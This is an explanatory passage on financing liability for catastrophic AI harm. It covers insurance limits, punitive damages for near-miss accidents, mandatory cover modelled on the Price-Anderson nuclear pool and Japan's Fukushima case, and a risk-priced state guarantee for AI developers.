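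Leading AI developers can get little insurance compared with the harm they might do. Press reports in October 2025 said OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with it said the true figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 0.006% of a $5 trillion loss.

Weil has proposed using damages for smaller accidents to make developers account for the risk of uninsurable ones. If an AI system did $1 million of damage in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. The developer would then pay while it still existed. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and courts can estimate how much worse they might have been.

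Governments could also require developers to hold insurance, as many do for drivers. This would ensure that some money was available for victims and would stop a company from avoiding liability by keeping its assets small. A developer could not operate if no insurer would cover it. But if the required cover were larger than insurers could provide, the rule would amount to a ban.

The nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to watch for carelessness at other plants.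 A similar pool might give AI companies a reason to inspect one another, although they would worry about revealing secrets to competitors.

Japan instead made nuclear operators' liability unlimited, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for a plant. The 2011 Fukushima disaster led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, and the government had to keep the operator solvent so that it could pay.

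A free state guarantee for AI developers would subsidize the most dangerous ones, but the government could charge for it. If a firm worth $800 billion had a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, a fair fee for covering the $4.2 trillion it couldn't pay would be $42 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the firm $21 billion a year, giving it a strong reason to invest in safety. Nobody can yet estimate such a risk with much confidence, and companies would lobby for a low estimate. But because the fee is collected in advance, it could encourage care even against a catastrophe with no survivors to sue.
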